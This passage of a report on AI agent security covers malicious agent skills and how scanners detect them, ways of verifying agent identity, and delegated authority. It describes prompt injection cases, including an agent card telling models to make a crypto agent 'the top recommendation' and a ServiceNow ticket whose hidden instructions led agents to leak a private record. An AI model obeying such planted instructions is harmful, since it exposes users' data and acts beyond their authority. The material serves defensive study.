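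An agent may overlook a hidden instruction, just as a reviewer may. When Guo and colleagues generated test skills, they kept a prompt injection only if the agent obeyed it or recognised it as an attack. Hidden instructions passed this check 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.7 per cent for skills whose whole stated purpose disguised the attack. Text that a reviewer can read and find reasonable may therefore be more dangerous than hidden text.

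### What scanners catch and miss

Guo and colleagues tested twelve scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The malicious skills were the 703 from ClawHub, 27 from the scanners' own test suites, and 3,214 that the researchers generated to cover a wider range of attacks. The harmless ones were ClawHub's most downloaded skills. These are the results for six of the set-ups.

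| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Scanners that look for known signs of malware raise few false alarms but miss most attacks. Scanners that use a language model to read a skill's prose and scripts together catch far more attacks, but they flag many skills that have a good reason to install software or ask for a password.

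Guo and colleagues conclude that detection falls sharply on prompt injection, and this is true of most of the scanners. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2 per cent of attacks in code, 74.8 per cent of those in prose, and only 35.8 per cent of the skills that insert false or biased content into an agent's answers. But Sentry's scanner caught 97.6 per cent of the prompt injections, and on these figures its main weakness is false alarms.

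The choice of test set can reverse the scanners' ranking. VirusTotal caught 21.6 per cent of the full set but 87.9 per cent of the ClawHub skills, most of which delivered recognisable malware. A marketplace that tested scanners only on past attacks might pick one that misses different kinds of attack. The generated skills are also an imperfect test, because a single language model wrote them and real attackers may write differently.

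Tools built for other purposes do worse. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged every malicious skill but also flagged all 4,000 harmless ones.

Chen and colleagues tested their scanner, SkillsMetric, which does not use a language model. It caught 93 per cent of the skills that sent data to an outsider, because reading a secret, encoding it and transmitting it leaves a recognisable trail. It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files. Deleting a folder is an ordinary command, and whether it is an attack depends on whose folder it is and why the skill deletes it. A list of forbidden commands therefore cannot include "delete" without blocking a great deal of useful software. The scanner also caught 5 of the 12 prompt injections, mostly because those 5 contained code. These groups are small and the researchers made the attacks themselves, so the exact percentages mean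 little and the reason for the failures is more informative.

SkillsMetric scanned the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 1.75 per cent. The highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools, which contain the same kinds of commands as malware.

Even a good scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a scanner catches 95 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, which is better than anything in the table. Applied to the collection that Liu and colleagues studied, it would give:

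- 157 malicious skills × 95% = about 149 correct flags
- 98,223 harmless skills × 2% = about 1,964 false alarms

That makes about 2,100 flags, of which 7 per cent are correct. On ClawHub, at the rate Snyk found, about 48 per cent of the same scanner's flags would be correct.

The trade-off is starker with real scanners. If their measured rates held for this collection, Sentry would raise about 23,000 flags, fewer than 1% of them correct. VirusTotal would raise about 130, a quarter of them correct, but would miss 123 of the 157 malicious skills. The harmless skills in the benchmark were popular ones that do a lot, so false alarms might be less common among ordinary skills. Still, no marketplace could remove everything a sensitive scanner flags. It needs a second stage of checking, like that of Liu and colleagues, who ran the candidates and then examined 762 of them by hand.

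Because malicious skills are rare, a "passed" badge also looks more impressive than it is. A scanner that passed every skill in the collection would be right 99.8 per cent of the time. Auditors can disagree, too. skills.sh's *virustotal-automation* (2026) records that one auditor failed a skill on 16 February 2026 because it fetched plans from a remote server. The site displayed a pass from another auditor for the same skill that day. One of the malicious TrojanPony skills was still listed on skills.sh in late November with three passes.

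These tests also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the scanner. In early June, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh. Its researchers concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes. A public scanner makes this easier because the attacker can run it before submitting the skill.

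### Which remedies would have helped?

Checking a publisher's digital signature would expose tampering on the way to the user, but it would not have affected AIR's demonstration, where the file stayed the same. TrojanPony even used a valid signature. Its skills included the genuine, signed update program for the text editor Notepad++, and that program then loaded the attacker's unsigned code from the same folder.

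Fixing the version is more useful against the clones that Zenity found. People who had installed a clean copy would have kept it when the attackers added the malicious code, but anyone who installed the skill later would still have received the bad version. Users also miss security fixes until somebody approves them. A fixed version does not cover an outside page unless the publisher includes a copy of that page in the package. Marketplaces could require publishers to include such copies for setup instructions, which would have blocked AIR's method.

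Reviewing a listing at each update lets the reviewer compare the new version with the previous one. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill in which three lines, added to the original 484, made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker. Someone reading the whole skill could easily miss those lines, but a comparison with the original would show them at once. However, when AIR replaced its web page, nothing in the marketplace changed, so there was no update to review. Regular checks of linked pages would help, as OpenAI's daily scans of plugin servers do, but an attacker could show the scanner a clean page and the agent a different one.

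Checks on publishers work best against bulk attacks. Two accounts published 81 per cent of the ClawHub sample, so a limit on how many skills a new account can publish would have forced the attackers to work much harder. Comparing submissions with one another would have exposed the 85 brand imitations, which shared 26 identical lines. Neither measure would have stopped the attacker who used a real developer's stolen token.

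Li and colleagues argue that the skill format has to change, because incremental measures cannot make up for a skill that never declares what it needs. The evidence supports at least part of this argument. In 73 per cent of the skills they confirmed, Liu and colleagues found behaviour that a user could not have inferred from the description. If a skill had to list the files and websites it uses, and the runtime blocked everything else, much of that behaviour would fail. But as with WebAgents, an attacker could still misuse whatever the list allowed, even if the skill ran in isolation.

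Marketplaces already respond to malicious listings by removing them. The registries took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, which protects people who have not yet installed them. Removal does less about copies. AIR still counted 413 forks (copies of a repository under other people's accounts) after the original TrojanPony account disappeared.

Removing a listing also leaves the skill on every computer where someone has installed it, and deleting those copies may not be enough. Guo and colleagues describe a skill that added a command to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every new session then fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. A runtime could refuse to start a withdrawn skill, much as WebAgents refuses a package whose publisher the user has stopped trusting, but it would also have to undo such changes.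 The user would still need to learn that the skill had been malicious and replace any passwords and keys it had already sent away.

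## How can one agent verify which agent it is dealing with?

Agents use keys to prove who they are as well as to open accounts, so a thief who steals one through a malicious skill can pass as its owner. The proof is usually a digital signature. The owner signs some data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the data was signed with that private key and has not changed since. A valid signature establishes much less than people tend to mean when they call an agent "trusted".

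### Five meanings of "trusted"

When the employee's travel agent contacts the airline's agent, "trusted" could mean five things, each of which needs its own evidence. It could mean that the airline published the agent, that the airline runs the copy that is answering, or that the agent represents the airline and may sell its seats. It could also mean that the agent can do what it advertises, such as rebooking a cancelled flight, or that it will behave properly, for instance by not sharing the employee's passport number.

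| Evidence | What it can support | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a package or agent card | Who published the agent | The publisher is dishonest, or somebody stole the key |
| Certificate (a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain, company or running program) | Who published it, or which copy is running | The issuer made a mistake, or the program has come under an attacker's influence since |
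| Verifiable credential (a signed claim about the agent by an outside issuer) | Whom it represents, or what it can do | The issuer checked very little, or the claim is out of date |
| Test record | What it can do under test conditions | The real job is different, or the publisher has changed the model |
| Reputation score | How it has behaved so far | Its behaviour changes, or fake customers supplied the ratings |

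An agent is distinct from a running copy of it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that one configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. They cite figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared keys. A log that records only a shared key cannot show which agent acted, let alone which copy.

Nothing in the table can guarantee how an agent will behave in future. Otsuka and colleagues write that current methods authenticate the container and not its content. An agent can pass every check and, a second later, read a web page that contains a prompt injection. Test records are also weaker evidence than they look, because agents can pass a narrow test and then fail when the tools or the goal change slightly (Tang and Saadé, 2026, *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*).

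A test record applies only to the version tested. Otsuka and colleagues describe one design that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to either invalidates the identity. A runtime could check this hash if it holds the agent's files. But the travel agent cannot hash a model on the airline's servers, so it would have to rely on a statement from the airline or from trusted hardware there. In either case, a prompt injection would not change the hash.

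A signed agent card can still be false, so an agent's claims about its abilities need separate checking. For *We Have All the Cards*, two people read 310 public cards and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and included an instruction to make it "the top recommendation".

The researchers also tested whether language models could catch such cards. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 97 per cent of 600 attacks that the researchers had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagging one of 60 unaltered cards. Mistral Nemo, a small open model, caught 34 per cent. On the 310 public cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 bad ones but also flagged 14 good ones, so more than a third of its warnings were wrong. All these tests concern the wording of the cards, and nobody checked whether the agents did what their cards described.

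### One connection, step by step

Suppose the travel agent requests a fare from the airline's agent, and each must verify the other's identity. No single standard covers the whole exchange, so the sequence below combines A2A with other methods.

The travel agent starts by fetching the airline's agent card over HTTPS from a standard location on the airline's domain. The server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This confirms that the travel agent has reached that domain, but not that the domain belongs to the airline. If a search result sent the agent to a lookalike domain, that domain's certificate would also be valid. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a related attack called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work.

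A signature on the card can expose that change. The publisher converts the card to a standard form, with fixed rules for order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs the result. The travel agent repeats the conversion and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the address.

However, the signature block can include a link to the public key. An attacker can sign a forged card with their own key and link to that key, and the signature will check out. The travel agent has to get the airline's key from a source it already trusts, or at least accept only a link to the airline's real domain. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, from the software company API7, explains that A2A leaves the operator to decide which signers to accept and where to get their keys.

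Even a genuine card doesn't show who is answering, because cards are public and anyone can serve a copy. When an agent connects to the address named in the signed card, the server there has to prove that it holds the key for its domain's certificate. An impostor who serves an unaltered copy of the card therefore only sends customers to the real airline.

The airline needs similar proof from the travel agent, which is harder to provide because the travel agent runs on the employee's computer. The agent's publisher can't put a private signing key in the package, since everyone who downloaded the package could copy the key. The runtime could create a new key for this one copy and obtain a certificate for it, but the airline would then have to trust whoever issued the certificate. A2A doesn't specify who should issue it. It lets the airline's card list the login methods it accepts, but the list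 is optional.

Many services accept a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. A proof-of-possession token is safer because it works only with a particular private key. The travel agent uses this key to sign each request's type, address and time, along with a nonce, a value it uses only once. Somebody who copies the token cannot sign new requests without the key, and the airline can reject a nonce it has already seen.

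Each side should also check whether the other's key is still good. A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically valid, so this check needs recent information, such as a list of revoked certificates or the publisher's current set of keys. If the travel agent relies on a set it saved yesterday, it may accept a key that the airline withdrew this morning.

The two agents can now open a session. With mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates, each can verify the identity of the other. But if the request goes through a company gateway, the airline receives only the gateway's certificate. The request therefore has to carry the travel agent's own signature. For OpenAgenet, the directory system described earlier, Xu proposes that this signature cover the caller, the target, a hash of the content, the time and a nonce.

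### Replay, misattribution and stolen keys

In a replay attack, an attacker resends a copy of a genuine message. How much the attacker gains depends on which parts of the message the sender signed. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which bots sign their requests to websites. The minimum signature covers the name of the website, but not the page, the type of request or the content. Anyone who sees such a request can attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.

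HTTPS hides requests from outsiders, so the attacker would need access to something such as a proxy or a server log. If the airline relied on the minimum signature alone, somebody who found the travel agent's fare search in a log could send a booking in its name. Agents can choose to sign the page and the content too. Meunier and Major did not require content signing because most bots only fetch pages, and the rule would force every bot to hold back data it would otherwise stream.

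An attacker can also impersonate another agent if a website checks signatures carelessly. Suppose the attacker publishes a key at their own address, and an airline's website saves it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but claims a travel publisher's address. If the website looks up saved keys without checking which address each came from, it will find the attacker's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the publisher. Because the website never visits the publisher's address, the publisher can't notice the fraud or stop it by changing keys. Meunier and Major require websites to look up the address and the key as a pair.

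A stolen key defeats all of these checks, because the thief's signatures are genuine. A thief who had the airline's card-signing key and could get a forged card to customers could redirect them to a false address. A thief with the key of one running copy could impersonate only that copy, and only until the certificate expires. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that keep credentials away from agents. The agent holds only a reference, and the vault makes the call or issues a single-use token. A malicious skill could not copy the key, but it might still get the agent to ask the vault for something harmful.

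### The main designs

Every design requires trust in somebody. They differ in whom, and in how quickly others learn that a key has gone bad.

| Design | Who must be trusted | How revocation works | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates, perhaps with a name service for agents | Certificate authorities, the domain name system and the operator of the name service | The authority revokes the certificate, or it expires | Certificates are standard on the web; name services for agents are immature |
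| Workload identities | The company's own certificate issuer and computers | Certificates expire quickly and the issuer stops renewing them | In production inside companies |
| Signed A2A cards | The publisher, and the source of its public key | Clients stop accepting the key, under rules that each operator sets | Version 1.0; signing is optional |
| Signed web requests | Whoever controls the address where the bot publishes its keys | The owner removes the key, and websites notice when they next fetch the set | Working-group draft with some early use |
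| Decentralised identifiers | The issuers of credentials, and the system that stores the identifiers | The owner replaces the key, or the issuer withdraws a credential | General web standards exist; versions for agents are drafts, pilots and a few products |

The workload approach treats an agent like any other running program. The main standard, SPIFFE, gives each program a name and a short-lived certificate. Before issuing a certificate, software called SPIRE checks facts about the program, including the account it runs under and the hash of its software image. This check, a form of attestation, prevents a rogue program on the same computer from getting another program's certificate just by asking for it.

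According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block runs agents this way in production. The approach suits a single company because that company controls the issuer, the computers and the agents. The airline, however, has no obvious reason to trust an issuer inside the employee's company. A draft that extends the approach to agents was far from finished when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April, and its security section contained only a note to write one.

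A2A cards have had a field for signatures since July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check them. The software kits took longer. Ghumare reports that the JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification. Public use still looks tiny. *We Have All the Cards* reports a scan of 36.1 million domains that found only 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The scan probably missed agents on subdomains and inside company networks. It also rejected cards without all the fields that version 1.0 requires, which would exclude many older ones. The paper does not report how many of the 310 were signed.

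Replacing a signing key does not revoke the old one. According to *card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, a card passes if at least one of its signatures is valid. A publisher can therefore sign with both the old key and the new one during a changeover without cutting off any clients. But if the old key was stolen, any client that still trusts it will also accept cards forged by the thief.

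Web Bot Auth simplifies key changes by using the address of a bot's keys as its identity, so websites still recognise the bot after its owner replaces every key. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) as a group draft on 1 September, according to the history on the draft's IETF page. That is an early stage, although some bots already send signatures in an older format. Another IETF draft, *Signature-Keys* (2026), would let the same header carry a key directly, point to a website's key, or include a chain of certificates, leaving the choice of trust model open.

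A decentralised identifier (DID) is controlled by its owner with a key, without an account at a central provider. It points to a document listing the owner's public keys and contact addresses. On its own, a DID shows only that the same key holder has returned. Evidence of anything more has to come from credentials, which *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes as claims signed by an issuer, such as a regulator or a model auditor, and kept by the agent. For example, a credential from an aviation regulator could show that a DID belongs to a licensed airline.

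Credentials can go out of date while an agent is running. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026; not the Xu behind OpenAgenet) therefore adds a check when two agents meet, to confirm that the other's context and abilities are still valid. OpenAgenet, which now has a public pilot, handles a similar problem for the organisations that run its registries. Each organisation needs both a current credential and an active status in the governance record, so a suspension can take effect before the credential expires.

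Name services for agents are the least developed of these designs. Du and colleagues describe the Agent Name Service, which would resolve agents' names much as DNS resolves website names and also support searches by ability. They consider it immature, with scaling problems still to solve. Anyone using it would also have to trust its operator.

### Why cheap identities undermine reputation

A reputation score is useful only if an agent cannot easily escape a bad one. Meunier and Major say that nothing in their scheme stops a bot from abandoning its address and setting up another, because the scheme is for honest bots that want websites to recognise them. If a new identity costs $10 and a fraudulent booking brings in $300, a fraudster can replace the identity after every fraud and still keep $290.

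One person can also run many identities at once, called a Sybil attack. A dishonest travel publisher could create a thousand fake customer agents and have them praise its service. Signatures would not expose the fake ratings, because each would be signed with a valid key. The TrojanPony campaign is suspected of exploiting the same weakness with fake GitHub stars.

A marketplace could treat every newcomer with suspicion, but honest newcomers would then struggle to get the work they need to build a record. It could instead make identities harder or more expensive to obtain. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) suggests that an issuer might verify that a company exists or charge $100. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses staking, in which a participant deposits money that it can lose for bad conduct. A deposit works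 only if it is larger than the likely gain from cheating, so a sum that would deter fraud over train tickets might be too small to deter fraud over company payments.

Even a score that no one has manipulated may not describe the agent that has it. If the airline replaces its agent's model, the old ratings stay attached to an agent that now works differently. And if thousands of copies share one publisher's score, a copy controlled by an attacker benefits from the good record of the others.

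### What it costs to identify everyone

Tying every agent to a verified person or company would make new identities much harder to get. In *ACPs*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that trusted providers such as telecom operators generate each agent's identifier from its owner's existing digital or communications identity. Such a link would also help investigators, who Tang and Saadé argue cannot reliably assign blame without knowing which agent acted, on whose authority and through which tools.

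Agent identifiers could let websites track people. If the employee's agent presents the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a divorce lawyer, anyone who combines their records can see that one person visited all three. Leaving out her name would protect her only until one of the sites learned it.

Web Bot Auth partly prevents user tracking because its signature identifies the company that provides the bot, not the user. But downloaded agents still have this problem, because each copy needs its own key for the airline to tell copies apart, and that key can be used to track the user.

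Rescorla and Barnes propose using anonymous credentials to control bots without identifying each one. A bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets certain requirements and gives it a signed endorsement. When the bot first visits a website, it shows that it has a valid endorsement from that anchor by using a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The website learns that the bot belongs to an approved group but not which member it is.

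To stop a bot from reusing one endorsement to get around a limit, the proof includes a number tied to the website's domain and the current period. If the bot tries again at the same site in the same period, the number is the same, so the site can refuse the second attempt. The number differs between sites, so they can't use it to link the bot's visits. Once its proof is accepted, the bot receives a credential for a fixed number of requests.

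With this arrangement, a website can no longer block a particular bot, audit its behaviour or build up a reputation for it, and a bot that can register easily can collect many credentials. Rescorla and Barnes say that their July draft has not had significant security analysis. In the travel example, anonymity would suit the fare search, where the airline mainly needs to limit the number of requests, but it would be of little use for the purchase, because the airline needs the passenger's name.

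### Central or decentralised registries?

Someone also has to decide which agents may join a registry and which must leave. Liu, Yu and colleagues favour a hierarchy in which a root server manages lower registration servers, with highly trusted organisations such as telecom carriers running them. They object that the more open Agent Network Protocol has no way to authenticate agents on entry or manage them afterwards. Like a platform catalogue, a central registry lets one operator screen those who join and revoke a bad identity in one place.

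*AgentDID* argues that central enrolment suits human users and fixed machines but not agents, which programs can create on demand and move between platforms. An agent that exists for two minutes can't wait for an application to be processed. An attacker who took over a central registry could also forge any agent's identity. Depending on the registry's design, its operator might be able to see which agents look each other up.

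Zhu and colleagues add that agents from different organisations often share no identity provider, so they need records that no single participant controls. A blockchain can supply these by making later changes easy to detect. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, a blockchain cannot determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or the information it retrieves is true. It would preserve a false claim about an airline's agent just as well as a true one. Because control is decentralised, an owner who loses the only private key may also have nobody to ask for a new one.

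The centralised and decentralised approaches overlap. Liu, Yu and colleagues want agents to authenticate each other directly, so that one server's failure does not stop everything, and they allow for a blockchain record. OpenAgenet uses decentralised identifiers but has a central Root that accepts or rejects listings. Nobody appears to have compared how much fraud the two approaches let through, and the published tests of decentralised systems mostly concern speed and scale.

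For agents that meet on the open web, domain names are probably the most practical way to verify identity for now. Anyone can buy one, websites already have ways to check them, and a well-known airline's domain is hard to take over. They suit an individual's agent less well, because its owner may not have a domain or want a public one. A decentralised identifier would suit that owner better, but an airline dealing with the agent would still want a credential from an issuer it recognised, and a few widely recognised issuers could have much the same power as a central registry.

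## Whose authority applies when one agent asks another to act?

Two agents can each prove who they are and still do something neither owner would have allowed. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for business software, published an example from Now Assist, ServiceNow's system for running agents. All the agents in the example were genuine and belonged to the same company.

### How a help-desk ticket exposed a private record

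The researcher, Aaron Costello, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. The first read help-desk tickets and sorted them into categories, and the second could read, create and change records. Costello also created an ordinary user, who could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As that user, Costello submitted a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it. The instructions were to copy the description of a private ticket into this one, and to find other agents to help if the agent could not do so alone. When the administrator ran the first agent on the ticket, it followed the instructions. It could not edit records, so Now Assist passed the job to the second agent, which copied the private text where the ordinary user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.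 In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account administrator rights and to email records out of the company.

Three default settings let the first agent recruit the second:

- The agents ran on a language model that supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another. Both of the models on offer supported it.
- Now Assist automatically put agents in the same chat channel into one team.
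- Now Assist marked every agent as discoverable when somebody published it.

A background component called the Orchestrator then searched the team for an agent that could do the job. AppOmni says most administrators don't realise this component exists, so they may not know that their agents can work together.

Another default, which an administrator could change, gave agents the rights of the person who started the interaction. In this case that was the administrator, who could open both tickets. The ordinary user had only written some text, so Now Assist never compared that user's rights with what the agents were doing. The agents therefore used the administrator's authority for somebody who lacked it, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

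ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Each setting is reasonable alone, but combining them with text from a stranger caused the problem. Agents have to find each other to share work, and running an agent with its user's rights is usually safer than giving it broad rights of its own.

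The label affects what a company does next. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, describes a different ServiceNow problem that let an outsider impersonate a user and do whatever that user could do. ServiceNow treated that problem as a vulnerability and sent out a fix, but customers affected by the agent settings had to change those settings themselves.

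### Have the defaults changed?

AppOmni recommended running powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action, and leaving off a setting that makes supervised tools run without approval. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* confirms that this setting is off by default. AppOmni also recommended putting agents in separate teams according to their jobs. A hidden instruction could still mislead the first agent, but that agent could no longer call on an agent in another team that edits records. Finally, AppOmni recommended monitoring agents for odd behaviour, and it sells a product for this.

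ServiceNow has since tightened several defaults. According to its *Now Assist AI Agents release notes* from March 2026, newly activated systems refuse access to agents unless an administrator allows it, whereas earlier releases allowed access by default. ServiceNow also requires "role masking" for agents that run with the rights of whoever is using them. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only the listed roles that the user also holds. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* explains how administrators can override this requirement but advises against it.

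The release notes mention no change to the automatic teams or to discoverability. They describe a new kill switch, but it looks for a record that triggers the same agent repeatedly, and Costello's ticket needed to work only once. ServiceNow has also loosened some defaults. *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* says that certain agents now switch on automatically when a new customer installs the product they belong to.

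Role masking would probably have stopped the agents from creating a new administrator, since neither agent needs that power for its normal work. It might not have protected the private ticket, because the second agent's job is to read and change records, so its list of roles would presumably have let it open both tickets.

### The rule for a chain of agents

The case broke a simple rule. When one agent asks another to act, the action should need no more authority than every party in the chain holds, and no more than the task requires. In set notation, if P₁ to Pₙ are the permissions of the parties and T is what the task needs, then:

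allowed actions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ ∩ T

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend narrowing authority at each handover. They also recommend that each agent check authorisation again before any privileged action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised it. They add that language models are especially prone to the confused deputy problem because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

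In the travel example, the employee asks the travel agent for a flight, and the travel agent asks the calendar agent when she is free. Suppose her employer has given the calendar agent access to everyone's calendar so that it can arrange meetings.

| Permission | Employee | Travel agent | Calendar agent | Needed for the task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See her free days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
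| Read her clients' names | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| See her manager's free days | No | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Move her meetings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

If the calendar agent checked only its own permissions, it would agree to all four requests. An instruction hidden in a hotel review could then get the travel agent to ask for the manager's calendar, and the calendar agent would supply it. The last row shows why the rule includes the task. Perhaps the employee once let the travel agent rearrange a difficult week for her, so all three parties are allowed to move her meetings, but finding this flight doesn't require moving them.

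For spending, the intersection is the lowest limit. If the company card allows $2,000, the employee has capped the travel agent at $800 and this trip has a budget of $500, the agent can spend up to $500.

Taken too literally, the rule would prevent agents from helping each other at all. The travel agent asks the calendar agent for the free days because it can't open the calendar itself. It needs the employee's permission to learn which days are free, but it doesn't need access to the calendar. Similarly, only the airline's agent can write to the booking system, but the employee is entitled to request a booking in her own name.

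Deciding who counts as a party is harder. If Now Assist had included the ordinary user in the chain, the intersection of permissions would have excluded the private ticket. But that user never asked an agent for anything, and a model gives no reliable sign of whose text it is following. It is better to limit the agent to what its task requires. Sorting a ticket requires reading that ticket and setting its category, so opening a different ticket falls outside the task no matter who suggested it.

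This works well for narrow jobs, but a request like "Sort out my trip" is much more open-ended, and somebody has to turn it into a list of permissions. An administrator can't write a list for every possible request. A language model can try, but even at the accuracy measured by the developers of the browser extension ceLLMate, an employee who gives her agent 20 tasks a day could expect about one wrong list a day.

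Some deployed systems already apply part of the rule. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how Now Assist can narrow a user's roles for a workflow, then for an agent, and again for some tools. Suppose an administrator has roles for tickets, payroll and user accounts. If a workflow limited to tickets and payroll calls an agent limited to tickets and user accounts, the agent can use only the tickets role.

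Now Assist does not narrow the roles of an agent that runs as an "AI user", which has its own fixed identity. Such an agent can have more rights than the person using it, so it can easily become a confused deputy. The main protection is the list of people who may call it.

Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a setting that leaves the system where the action happens to check the user's permissions. In an example from Workato's *Agent Studio security*, a skill for updating sales records works for a manager whose Salesforce account permits the update and fails for an employee whose account doesn't. This keeps the agent within the user's rights, but it doesn't limit a manager's agent to the current task.

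### How tokens pass authority along

Software usually passes authority from one system to another as a token. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program use an account on another service without the password, has had a method called token exchange since 2020. The travel agent sends the employee's token to an authorisation server and asks for a new one to use with the calendar agent. The new token can show that the travel agent is acting for the employee. If the calendar agent then exchanges that token for one to use with the calendar system, the next token can name the calendar agent as the one now acting and list the travel agent as the previous one.

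Recording the chain this way does not enforce the rule, because under the standard a service bases its decision on the employee and the agent currently acting, and treats earlier agents only as background information. The authorisation server therefore has to narrow the permissions at each exchange. The standard also permits exchanges that leave the agents out, in which case the final token looks as if the employee had acted herself.

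A second method, used by a 2014 Google token format called macaroons, lets each holder narrow a token without contacting a server. The employee's runtime could take a token that permits travel purchases, add "under $500" and "Thursday only", and pass it to the travel agent. Each restriction irreversibly changes the token's cryptographic signature, so the travel agent can add further limits but can't remove these.

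Capabilities address the confused deputy problem most directly. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, when he described a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission gave the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The trick would have failed if the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file instead of just its name, because the user had none for the billing file.

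The same approach would have protected the private ticket. The first agent would have held one capability to read the new ticket and another to set its category. It could still have asked the second agent to open the private ticket, but it would have had no capability to send with the request. This works only if the second agent has no standing rights of its own, which would mean rebuilding most company software.

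| Method | How authority becomes narrower | What the token records about the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A server can reduce permissions each time it issues a new token | The user and the current agent, and sometimes earlier agents |
| Narrowing token | Each holder can add limits that later holders can't remove | The limits, but not necessarily who added them |
| Basic capability | The holder passes on only the permission that the job needs | Nothing about who passed it on |

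### What the checks cost

In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built and measured a system that lets users decide which agents may contact theirs. They note that earlier proposals had mostly not been built. One of these, by South and colleagues, extends OAuth so that users can issue delegation tokens to their agents. It also uses software to turn instructions in ordinary language into structured permissions for the user to review.

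In SAGA, a central service called the Provider registers users and agents and stores a contact policy for each agent. When the travel agent wants to reach the calendar agent, the Provider checks the calendar agent's policy and gives the travel agent a one-time key that the calendar agent's owner deposited earlier. The two agents verify each other's certificates and use their keys to compute a shared secret. The calendar agent then makes a token and encrypts it with that secret. The token contains a random number, its issue and expiry times, a maximum number of requests, and the travel agent's public key. The travel agent attaches the token to every request until the token expires or reaches its request limit, then goes back to the Provider for another one-time key.

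Most of the cost comes from these trips to the Provider. For m requests, with Q requests allowed per token, Syros and colleagues calculate the total delay as:

delay = (round trip to the Provider + 7 milliseconds of cryptography) × (m ÷ Q, rounded up)

In a test with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider in the western United States, and with ten requests allowed per token, SAGA added 165 milliseconds to each task. This was about 0.3 per cent of the time two agents took to arrange a meeting, 0.6 per cent for an expense report and 0.05 per cent for a blog post. Nearly all the rest was the language models' running time, so faster models would make SAGA's share larger.

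Users can set Q, the number of requests each token allows, higher for speed or lower for safety. If each renewal takes 165 milliseconds, renewals add 16.5 seconds to 100 requests with one request per token, and 1.65 seconds with ten. A token good for all 100 would cut the delay to 0.165 seconds, but an attacker who took over the travel agent could then make 100 requests before the Provider checked the policy again.

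Syros and colleagues also tried eight attacks on SAGA, which rejected seven of them, including attempts with expired tokens and with a token issued to a different agent. In the eighth, the malicious agent had a valid token of its own, and the other agent accepted its requests until the token expired. The researchers consider this a short window of vulnerability that SAGA limits but doesn't eliminate.

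The design also depends on the Provider's honesty. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), a later paper on SAGA, describes the Provider as both the registry and the access control engine. SAGA assumes that the Provider may be curious about its users' traffic but will follow the rules. A Provider that broke the rules could give keys for contacting an agent to someone the agent's owner had blocked.

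### Why a valid token doesn't show what the user wanted

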